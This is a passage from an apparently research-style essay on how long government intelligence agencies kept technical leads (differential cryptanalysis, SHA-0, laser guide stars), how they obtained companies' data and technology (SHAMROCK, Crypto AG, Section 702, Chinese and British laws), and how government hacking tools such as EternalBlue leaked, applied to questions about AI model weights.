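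IBM's designers chose the S-boxes so that no output difference could come from more than a quarter of the pairs. They also arranged the wiring so that differences had to pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over the 12 rounds that an attacker cannot sidestep, that makes about 19 S-boxes, and the chance of following the pattern is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{19} \approx \frac{1}{275 \text{ billion}}.$$

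Researchers who published openly worked out the method in stages. Bert den Boer used part of it against another cipher in 1988. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Shamir and his colleague Eli Biham soon generalized it. Their paper *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reports breaking an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on all sixteen rounds needed about 160 trillion chosen messages. That is about 1/450 of the number of possible keys, but Coppersmith objected that the comparison makes the attack look more practical than it is. An attacker can try keys on his own computers but has to get the victim's machine to encrypt the chosen messages.

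Coppersmith wrote that the decision to keep the design rules secret followed discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. He did not say that the agency asked for secrecy, but the journalist Steven Levy reported that it did, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. Either way, the case supports the access claim, since an intelligence agency had access to a company's discovery from the start and the discovery stayed unpublished for sixteen years. The agency may not have learned anything from it, however, because the remark about an American advantage suggests that the NSA already had the technique. If so, IBM had independently rediscovered a government secret, and the real lag before publication was longer than sixteen years.

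### The correction to SHA

The NSA also designed a hash function called SHA, which the standards bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued in 1993. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA's is 160 bits long. People sign the fingerprint instead of the file, so a forger who can make two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. Finding a collision by trying files at random should take about 2^80 attempts.

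In 1995 the government altered the standard to correct what it called a technical weakness, which it did not describe. The NSA had reportedly found an attack. Chabaud and Joux explained the weakness three years later in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. They used a relative of differential cryptanalysis to find collisions in the original version with about 2^61 attempts, some 500,000 times fewer than random trial. Their method was no better than random trial against the corrected version.

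The only correction was a one-bit shift. SHA takes sixteen 32-bit words, stretches them into eighty and mixes these together. Chabaud and Joux changed one bit in one word, then changed bits in the next five words to cancel the effect. They could not alter the eighty words freely, because all of them derive from the first sixteen. But the original SHA stretches each of the 32 bit positions separately, so they could test all 65,536 patterns for a single position, and they found 128 that met their basic conditions. The one-bit shift mixes the positions together, which prevents splitting up the search this way.

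The lag here was about three years, and the NSA unintentionally helped to shorten it. Because the standard was public, the agency had to publish its repair, and anyone who compared the two versions could see that a flaw existed and which line of the design contained it. Xiaoyun Wang, a Chinese mathematician, found an attack on the original version in 1997, a year before the French paper. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French military electronics centre, so a French government laboratory published details of the flaw that the NSA had withheld.

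It is uncertain whether the outsiders who attacked SHA-0 in 1998 found the same flaw that led the NSA to withdraw it. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) says that the 1998 attack only partially explains the withdrawal. The agency may have had a better attack, in which case outsiders took longer than three years to match it.

### Laser guide stars

Pockets of warm and cool air bend starlight unevenly, so it is blurred when it reaches the ground. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy, now called adaptive optics. An instrument measures the blurring on a bright reference star, and a flexible mirror changes shape fast enough to cancel it. But at visible wavelengths, less than 1% of the sky is close enough to a bright star for full correction. The American armed forces had the same problem as astronomers, because they wanted to photograph satellites and aim laser weapons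 through the atmosphere.

The American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992) traces the military solution to Julius Feinleib, who worked for a small company in Massachusetts. In 1981 he suggested, in a classified proposal to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that a laser beam could create an artificial star by scattering off air a few kilometres up. In 1982 the physicist Will Happer improved on the idea in a secret report for Jason, a group of scientists who advise the government. He proposed a laser tuned to the yellow light of sodium, which would light up a natural layer of sodium atoms at least 90 km above the ground. Light from that height passes through nearly the same air as starlight. Some people at the 1982 meeting said they were sorry they could not tell astronomers.

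Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the idea of the artificial star in France in 1985. *Laser Guide Star Adaptive Optics*, a later review, treats their proposal and Happer's as independent. In 1987 two researchers at the University of Illinois began repeating the Pentagon's work without knowing it.

The idea stayed secret for only about four years, but the military kept its lead in building the equipment for longer. An Air Force team under Robert Fugate measured atmospheric distortion with a laser beacon in 1983. A group from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used one to sharpen images of a star in August 1988, and Fugate's team achieved continuous correction the following February. According to Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging*, nearly 400 people crowded in to hear Fugate tell the American Astronomical Society about the work on 27 May 1991, and they fell silent when he showed them an image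 of a double star more than 25 times sharper than one from an ordinary telescope. French and Illinois astronomers had known the principle for years, but the audience was stunned by how much the Pentagon had already done with it.

Officials released the research partly because they knew, from the open literature and from a manager at the National Science Foundation, that astronomers were about to repeat it at public expense. The Cold War was also ending, and the missile-defence programme had cancelled its ground-based laser. Fugate thought the release would probably have been impossible without the political change. Getting every interested agency to agree still took about a year.

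### Efforts to restrain outside researchers

Governments also tried to stop outsiders from publishing. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who wrote as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society IEEE that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break arms-export rules. Hellman's group was due to speak at an upcoming IEEE conference. The conference went ahead, and on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' work himself to spare them the legal risk. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to license such publications would be unconstitutional.

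The government had clearer power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. According to the patent office (Federal Register, 2025), its commissioner must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency considers that publication would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had tried to patent. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. The NSA then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily submit papers to the agency for review before publication.

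The Act remains in heavy use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, up from 5,915 in 2020. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives 6,543 for 2025, which is consistent with the official series but does not come from it. Agencies can renew an order every year without limit, and the government rescinded only 81 orders between 2020 and 2024, or about 0.3% of the total per year.

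These numbers are little guide to how long the inventions stay unknown, because an order silences one inventor and has no effect on anyone elsewhere who has the same idea. Independent inventors like Davida receive a minority of the orders, only 25 of the 125 new ones in 2023 and none of the 356 in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force asked for most of the 2024 orders, while the NSA asked for two, its first in at least five years. Orders on private inventors are still legally doubtful, because they restrain speech before it happens, but nobody had successfully challenged one in court by 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

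American law could not have prevented most of the rediscoveries, because the researchers were outside the United States. Biham and Shamir were in Israel, Foy and Labeyrie in France, Chabaud and Joux also in France, and Wang in China.

### How long the leads lasted

| Secret | First holder | Open researchers | How the lead ended | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key principle | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Rediscovery | Nearly 7 years |
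| RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Rediscovery | 3 to 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974, and the NSA | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | Rediscovery | About 16 years |
| Laser guide star, the idea | DARPA, 1981 | Foy and Labeyrie, 1985 | Rediscovery | About 4 years |
| Laser guide star, sharpened images | Lincoln Laboratory, August 1988 | Astronomers, May 1991 | Declassification | 33 months |
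| Flaw in SHA | NSA, by 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | Rediscovery, after a hint | About 3 years |

Growth in the number of open researchers is a natural explanation for the shorter lags later on. If each of *n* people working on a problem has a chance *p* of solving it in a given year, the average wait for a solution is about

$$\frac{1}{np},$$

so ten times as many people would cut a wait of twenty years to two. In 1970 hardly anyone outside government and a few companies worked on ciphers. DES gave academics a common target, and by the 1990s they had conferences and journals devoted to the subject. They could also build on one another's results, as Chabaud and Joux did when they adapted differential cryptanalysis to SHA. The searchers need not even be people, since AI companies disclosed cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found in 2026.

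Six rows are too few to establish a trend, though, and the secret with the longest lag began four years after the first one in the table. Demand may explain the order better than numbers do. Banks and businesses needed public-key cryptography, and astronomers badly needed guide stars. Only intelligence agencies had much reason to develop ways of breaking ciphers before there was a public one worth attacking.

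The table also depends on what the holders chose to disclose. If GCHQ had kept its papers secret and Coppersmith had stayed silent, the record would show Diffie and Hellman, and then Murphy, as the first discoverers, with no government lead. Foreign agencies may have found differential cryptanalysis too, and would have had the same reason to keep it secret. The table leaves out ideas that outsiders had first. Schneier notes that the British made no claim to have anticipated two other public-key systems, the knapsack and El Gamal methods, and a fair measure of the government's lead would have to account for these.

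Secrets that nobody has rediscovered or released are missing from these examples. Johnson's history records that in the 1970s a panel under William Perry, later Secretary of Defense, told the NSA that it was close to a codebreaking success comparable to those of the Second World War. The agency started a large, expensive project to pursue it. In the published version of the history, black boxes cover the names of the target ciphers and most of the results.

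## How agencies obtained what companies held, 1945–2023

The NSA learned what IBM knew about ciphers by working with the company on DES. When no such partnership was available, agencies asked companies for favours, secretly bought one company, invested in start-ups and served orders that companies could not lawfully refuse. They usually got something, but it was mostly customers' messages rather than the technology that the access claim is about.

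### The telegraph companies

During the Second World War, military censors received every international telegram under American censorship laws and passed relevant foreign ones to military intelligence. This arrangement was due to end with the war. On 18 August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, the Army's codebreaking agency sent two men to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies to keep handing over telegrams voluntarily, so that the Army could read those of foreign governments.

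*National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by Frank Church's Senate committee thirty years later, says that an official at ITT refused to take part. Western Union agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army men went back to ITT on 21 August and suggested to a vice-president that his company "would not desire to be the only non-cooperative company on this project". ITT's president agreed that day, at most three days after the refusal, on the same condition as Western Union. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but ITT and Western Union had joined by 1 September, and RCA, the third company, by 9 October.

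The companies stayed nervous. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following year his office tried to relax the law against disclosing telegrams. A Senate committee approved the change, though not unanimously, but Forrestal's representative dropped it to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. The companies received one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked for another.

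The programme, known as SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA in 1952. At first the staff sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and the volume probably ruled out selecting messages by their content. RCA later began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search it electronically, including for Americans whose names other agencies had put on a watch list. The companies had not agreed to this expansion. They believed that the agency was extracting only foreign traffic, and none of them checked. In the programme's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

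By then few people at the companies knew why the arrangement existed. In 1968 a vice-president of Western Union's international business found the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's own transmission room. The courier who collected the film said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company went on supplying one country's traffic until 1972, when its officials discovered the practice again and stopped it. The Secretary of Defense ended the whole programme on 15 May 1975. The NSA said that SHAMROCK had lost its value and that the risk of exposure had grown.

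The Church Committee (1975) reported at a public hearing that the companies had decided at the outset not to keep any documents. The account of ITT's refusal comes from an Army officer's letter about the New York trip, and other refusals may have gone unrecorded.

### Crypto AG

Foreign governments encrypted their most sensitive telegrams, so agencies could not always read the copies they got from telegraph companies. Many of these governments bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm whose founder, Boris Hagelin, had made his fortune supplying code machines to American troops. Miller (2020), in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, told the firm's secret history using a classified CIA account and a parallel German one. Officials in neither country disputed the documents' authenticity.

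In 1951 Hagelin agreed over dinner with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker models to everyone else. In 1960 the CIA strengthened the arrangement with a payment of $855,000 and a retainer of $70,000 a year. Then electronic circuits began to replace gears, and Hagelin needed outside help to keep up, which the NSA provided. In 1967 Crypto AG brought out the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed completely.

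A cipher machine of this kind combines each message with a long stream of characters that should look random and never repeat. The NSA's design produced a stream that repeated at fairly short intervals, but the weakness was hard to see because the stream still looked random. When two stretches of text are encrypted with the same part of the stream, an analyst can combine them to cancel the stream out, leaving a mixture of two plain messages that is far easier to untangle. Such rigging sometimes reduced codebreaking time from months to seconds.

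In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, and Liechtenstein lawyers hid their ownership. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

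Crypto AG is the most complete example of an agency controlling a company, but it is weak evidence for the access claim because the important technology went from the NSA to the company. The agencies wanted Crypto for its customers, who trusted a Swiss manufacturer and would not have bought a cipher machine from the CIA.

The operation was also slow to leak, and as with Ultra, the public was among the last to know. The press did not expose the ownership until February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase. But the Soviet Union and China suspected the firm's Western ties and never bought its machines. Several European services had heard about the American arrangement, or guessed it, before 1970, and France tried to buy the company itself. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known of the ownership since 1993. According to *The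 report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages and failed to tell the responsible minister.

### In-Q-Tel and Keyhole

By the late 1990s Silicon Valley was producing technology that the CIA lacked. Sue Gordon, a CIA officer who later became the second most senior American intelligence official, told the journalist Erik German that small firms could not find a way to sell to the agency. The government's purchasing system suited large defence contractors. German (2025) recounts in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* that the agency responded in 1999 with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment fund that works only for the American government. The fund takes stakes in young companies, introduces them to users inside the agencies and counts a trial or an adoption as success, whether or not the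 investment makes money.

Keyhole, a small Californian company, made software that let people fly over a three-dimensional model of the Earth built from satellite and aerial photographs. In-Q-Tel invested in February 2003 on behalf of the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the intelligence agency responsible for maps. According to In-Q-Tel (2003), the agency was using the software at the Pentagon within two weeks and also used it to support American troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in October 2004 and turned its product into Google Earth.

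A company's technology had reached an intelligence agency in two weeks, which was possible because it was already finished and on sale. Estate agents used it, and television networks used it to show viewers flyovers of Iraqi cities. In-Q-Tel also paid to adapt the software to government data, which an ordinary customer might not have obtained. The case is good evidence that agencies can quickly get what a willing company sells, but it is little evidence about technology that a company would rather keep to itself.

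In-Q-Tel's briefings are less visible than its investments but may matter more. It looks into about 1,000 companies a year and briefs the agencies even on those it does not invest in. Its chief executive recalled a CIA science director who valued the fund because it meant "no surprises". In 26 years it helped launch more than 800 companies, or about 31 a year, which is roughly 3% of the number it now examines annually. The rest did not necessarily turn the CIA down, since the fund may have had no use for them. The agencies therefore learn what most of these companies have without obtaining it, and Wiener's argument about the atomic bomb was that knowing something exists is itself valuable.

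### Section 702 and PRISM

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the American government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), the government does this by compelling help from companies that the law classes as electronic communication service providers. Such a company must assist once the Attorney General or the Director of National Intelligence sends it a directive.

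PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed, relied on this power. A leaked NSA slide (2013) lists the date collection from each company began, and Bekker (2013) gives the month for Apple.

| Company or service | Collection began | Months after Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 September 2007 | – |
| Yahoo | 12 March 2008 | 6 |
| Google | 14 January 2009 | 16 |
| Facebook | 3 June 2009 | 21 |
| PalTalk | 7 December 2009 | 27 |
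| YouTube | 24 September 2010 | 36 |
| Skype | 6 February 2011 | 41 |
| AOL | 31 March 2011 | 43 |
| Apple | October 2012 | 61 |

Microsoft's date is earlier than section 702 because Congress had passed a temporary version of the power in August 2007.

The dates in the table don't reliably show how hard each company resisted, because the slide doesn't give the date of the NSA's first request and late dates have other possible explanations. PhoneArena's *NSA's PRISM may be bigger than we thought* took Apple's late date as a sign of resistance, but Apple launched iMessage and iCloud only in October 2011, so it previously had less to collect. Collection from YouTube began 20 months after collection from Google, even though Google already owned YouTube. Yahoo did resist, fighting its orders in the secret surveillance court under the threat of a $250,000-a-day fine, and lost in 2008. BuzzFeed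 News' *Reports* relayed the Washington Post's remark that Twitter was "conspicuous by its absence" from the list, but that doesn't establish that Twitter refused, since most of what its users wrote was public.

In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to close a gap in the government's power to compel companies. The surveillance courts had ruled that one unnamed company, reportedly an operator of data centres, fell outside the old definition, and Congress acted within about a year of the final ruling. The new definition covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from exceptions such as hotels, restaurants and homes.

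Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Collection continued because the court's existing authorisation outlasts the statute, and companies still have to comply with it. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers nevertheless feared a court challenge, during which companies might stop handing over material. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a renewal soon so that companies would not refuse to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Officials evidently do not expect companies to cooperate out of patriotism, as companies did in 1945.

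### China's intelligence and flaw-reporting laws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Its wording is broad enough to cover technology as well as data. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, has relied on Chinese lawyers' opinions that the law doesn't oblige it to put back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the exact wording hardly matters when a company can't realistically refuse the state. He is probably right, but the public evidence is mostly the text of the law, with few documented cases of its use.

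A narrower rule from 2021 is better evidence. Since September of that year, companies that make or supply software and network products in China have had to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, often before they can repair it. A hacker can start writing an exploit from a report of an unrepaired flaw, so the state obtains technical knowledge through this rule, not just customers' messages.

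Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute. They found that the industry ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. The intelligence ministry therefore has a channel to the reports, but how it uses them is less certain. Microsoft noticed that Chinese state hackers used more zero-days in the rule's first year and thought the rule was a likely reason, but hackers can also find or buy flaws elsewhere.

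Chinese officials have punished a company for being slow to report a software flaw to the government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used inside a vast number of other products, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later, and suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

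### British capability notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers serve a technical capability notice, which orders a communications company to stay able to carry out future warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied, and the company must not reveal that the notice exists. This comes closer to a demand for technology than section 702 does, because the company may have to redesign its product, but the purpose is still to read customers' data.

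In the best-known case, the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple declined to build one and instead stopped offering British customers the optional feature that encrypts backups so that even Apple cannot read them. In August the American intelligence director said that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users. Withdrawing the feature protected Apple's foreign customers and avoided weakening the product, but it left new British customers with backups that Apple can read and therefore hand over under a warrant.

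### What refusals delayed and what they prevented

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 is the most useful refusal on record because the Bureau was asking for technology. It had an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses at its passcode and might erase itself after ten. Without these protections, a computer could have tried one passcode about every 80 milliseconds. If the passcode had four digits, trying all of them would have taken

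$$10{,}000 \times 0.08 \text{ seconds} = 800 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over 13 minutes. The FBI could not simply write the necessary software itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. On 16 February a court ordered Apple to help.

Apple refused, arguing that the tool would endanger every iPhone. On 28 March, before any higher court had ruled, the government withdrew because an outside party had got into the phone. Apple's refusal delayed access to this phone by 41 days and, more importantly for the company, prevented a precedent that a court could make a company write and sign software against its own product. The FBI's director said the outsider's method did not work on newer models, so it was a poor substitute for the tool the Bureau had requested.

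Encryption has protected users' data from agencies better than legal resistance has. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so an order to the company produces little. WhatsApp finished introducing it for more than a billion users in April 2016. That year, American prosecutors demanded records from Signal, another messaging service, which could supply only the dates a user's account was created and last connected. An agency can still break into a phone and read the messages there, but it has to do so one target at a time, which rules out surveillance on the scale of SHAMROCK.

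A few companies have shut down or left a country. Lavabit, an email service that Snowden used, shut down in August 2013 after a court ordered it to surrender the key protecting all its customers' traffic. Its owner had already handed over the key, but there was no longer a service to use it on. Google closed its search site in mainland China in 2010, after hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. Closing the site reduced Google's exposure to Chinese legal demands but did not protect it from theft by hackers abroad.

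### From customers' data to a company's technology

Few of these cases show a company's technology reaching an agency. SHAMROCK and PRISM gave agencies messages, and Crypto AG did the same using technology the NSA already had. DES, Keyhole and the Chinese flaw reports are better evidence for the access claim. In DES and Keyhole, the two American cases, the company was willing and the agency offered it something in return, such as expertise or money. Apple's clash with the FBI is the closest American case to a contested demand for technology, and Apple did not comply.

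American law also gives the government a routine procedure for obtaining data, Section 702, but nothing comparable for designs or software. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, reviewed ten tools that the government might use to influence AI under existing law. They thought three could help make AI technology available for national security. Research funding was already in use, and it gives the government a great deal of access through classified projects but little through ordinary science grants. Competition lawsuits could put pressure on a large company, but tradition and law make them hard to use for security purposes. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence, was the most direct. They judged its use on AI unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially, which had arguably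 happened by the time of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

This history applies best to agencies' use of AI as a product. A company that sells access to its model already has something an agency can buy, as Keyhole did, and the obstacles mostly involve contracts and secure networks. The history of orders for data also applies. Companies store people's conversations with chatbots much as they store emails, and section 702 could plausibly let agencies collect the conversations of foreigners abroad. It would not give them the model's weights, because those are not anyone's communications.

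The historical record only weakly supports the expectation that agencies could obtain AI companies' weights and training methods. The Army overcame ITT's refusal partly because there were only three important telegraph companies and none wanted to be the exception, and the number of companies building frontier models is also small. The defence that has worked best for messaging services is to avoid holding the keys to customers' messages, as WhatsApp does, but a company that runs its own model has to keep the weights somewhere. However, a large AI company has lawyers, money and public attention that the telegraph executives of 1945 lacked, and it can fight an order in open court as Apple did. Nobody knows how such a case would end, because the FBI found another way into the phone in Apple's case before the courts could decide.

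## Government hacking tools that got out, 2013–2026

Intelligence agencies also develop their own technology, including exploits for flaws in commercial software. Like a model's weights, a finished exploit is a file that a thief can use immediately. Exploits are the best-measured test of the claim that government-held technology leaks slowly, because several collections have leaked on known dates and two groups of researchers have estimated how often outsiders find the same flaws.

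### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that took over Windows computers across a network without anyone clicking a link. According to the Washington Post, the agency had used it for more than five years before it became public, and some officials had debated whether the flaw it exploited was too dangerous to hide from Microsoft.

In the summer of 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, security companies' name for a hacking team they identify with the NSA. How the Shadow Brokers got the files is still not publicly known. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, considered them Russian and probably linked to the government. After learning of the theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers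 published EternalBlue in a batch of tools on 14 April, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions.

On 12 May, 28 days after publication, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world. It locked people's files, demanded payment and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like another ransom attack but destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at companies in many other countries. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

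EternalBlue stayed secret from the public for more than five years, which fits the claim that government technology leaks slowly. But after it leaked, attackers needed less than eleven weeks to use it in two worldwide attacks, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb using stolen designs. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it and were still unprotected.

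### Copies in Chinese hands

*Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the American security company Symantec, showed that a group the company calls Buckeye had used versions of the Equation Group's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec does not name countries, but other security companies link Buckeye to China. According to HSToday, the group began using the tools in March 2016, starting with a variant of DoublePulsar, a program that keeps a hidden way into a computer. The public could download DoublePulsar about 13 months later. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that the company had never seen such a case.

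Buckeye's versions differed from the published ones, so the group probably had its own source. Symantec thought Buckeye might have captured the code when the NSA attacked the group's computers, and then built its own version. The Hacker News (2019) lists two other explanations, for which Symantec saw less evidence. Buckeye may have taken the tools from a badly secured Equation Group server, or an insider may have passed them on. If Buckeye did capture the code, it got it much as Germany got the magnetron from a crashed bomber, except that the attack itself would have put the code on Buckeye's computers.

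Check Point, an Israeli security company, found a similar case two years later. *The Story of Jian* (2021) examines an exploit that other experts had attributed to APT31, a Chinese group. The researchers compared its code with the leaked American tools and concluded that APT31 had copied EpMe, which the Equation Group developed in 2013. Check Point's summary, *Jian*, says APT31 made the copy in 2014 and was using it by 2015. Staff at the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught the copy in use and told Microsoft, which repaired the flaw in March 2017. Check Point took Lockheed Martin's involvement as a hint that APT31 had attacked an American target.

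EpMe therefore reached a Chinese group after about one year and the public after about four. Until 2021 the published record credited APT31 with an exploit that it had copied, so anyone measuring rediscovery from that record would have counted a leak as an independent discovery. These findings depend on private companies' comparisons of code and on their practice of treating the Equation Group as the NSA.

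### Vault 7

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, leaked the agency's collection of hacking tools. He copied the files in April 2016, before he left the agency, and WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began to release them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. They described the CIA's methods of breaking into phones, computers and televisions. One jury could not agree on the main charges against Schulte, but another convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for unrelated offences involving images of child abuse.

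WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, so nothing on the scale of WannaCry followed. But an internal inquiry, parts of which Senator Ron Wyden made public in 2020, found that CIA staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency could not tell exactly how much the thief had taken. The agency had learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, nearly eleven months after it happened. The investigators acknowledged that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the agency might still not have known. General Groves likewise did not know at the time that spies had given the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

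### A contractor's sale

Governments buy many of their exploits, so people outside the government know the secret from the start. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for RAND, put the number of companies selling to the United States and its allies at about two dozen. Buyers generally insist on exclusive rights but can do little to check whether sellers honor them. One group of developers told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several customers.

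The most serious known leak by this route involves Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits. Its Australian general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. Over three years from 2022, he stole at least eight exploit components that Trenchant had meant to sell only to the American government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. SecurityWeek reported that court documents suggest the broker was Operation Zero, which offers tens of millions of dollars for phone exploits.

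Williams also took payment for follow-on support, so the broker could ask for help with anything missing from the stolen files. He was senior enough to direct suspicion elsewhere, and reportedly blamed one of Trenchant's developers for a leak and fired him. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He had reportedly made $1.3 million from the sales. By his own admission, they cost his employer $35 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*.

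Prosecutors have not said which components Williams sold or when Trenchant finished them, so it is unknown how quickly they leaked. Any of them that Trenchant wrote during the years of the thefts must have reached the broker within about three years, and possibly within days.

A week after the sentencing, Google's security researchers reported on a kit of iPhone exploits that its developers had named Coruna. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit contained 23 exploits, which formed five complete sequences for taking over a phone. They worked on versions of iPhone software that Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023.

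VPN Central's *Google* traces the spread of the Coruna kit through 2025. In February, Google's researchers saw a customer of a surveillance company using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians who visited certain websites, and later in the year it appeared in much broader campaigns. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that hackers who wanted money were using it by then. The newest software it targeted was already more than a year old in February 2025, but many people do not update their phones.

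Coruna's origin is less certain. Google did not name the developers, and the idea that the kit came from Trenchant through Williams is an inference. It fits the facts that Trenchant developed iPhone exploits, Williams's buyer counted the Russian government among its customers, and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna. But the earliest user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, who may have obtained the kit through an ordinary commercial sale unrelated to Williams.

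### How often outsiders find the same flaw

An agency can also lose an exploit without theft if someone else finds the same flaw. To measure how often this happens, Ablon and Bogart studied records from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY to protect its identity. BUSBY gave them details of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, including many that were still secret, but withheld another 20 to 30 because they were too sensitive. Its collection is a reasonable substitute for an agency's because some of its members had worked for governments and governments used its products.

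Ablon and Bogart knew when BUSBY had found the flaws behind 127 of the exploits and whether those flaws were still secret. Using a method from medical research that accounts for flaws still secret when the study ended, they estimated that a flaw stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months and half within about five years, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no significant link between how long a flaw lasted and features such as the operating system or whether the program's source code was open, but the sample was small.

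They also estimated what share of a stockpile becomes public in a year, if its owner regularly throws out the exploits that no longer count as secret. In the median year it was 5.76%. This figure is hard to square with the other one. If flaws become public at a steady rate and last *L* years on average, the share that becomes public each year is

$$r = 1 - e^{-1/L}.$$

An average life of 6.9 years gives a share of 13.5%, more than twice the published 5.7%. The published share would mean an average life of about 17 years.

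The calculations probably differ partly because they used different exploits. The stockpile used for the yearly share includes flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the software and flaws whose status was unclear, both of which the estimate of average life leaves out. The yearly share is also a median of years that varied widely, so a few very bad years hardly affect it.

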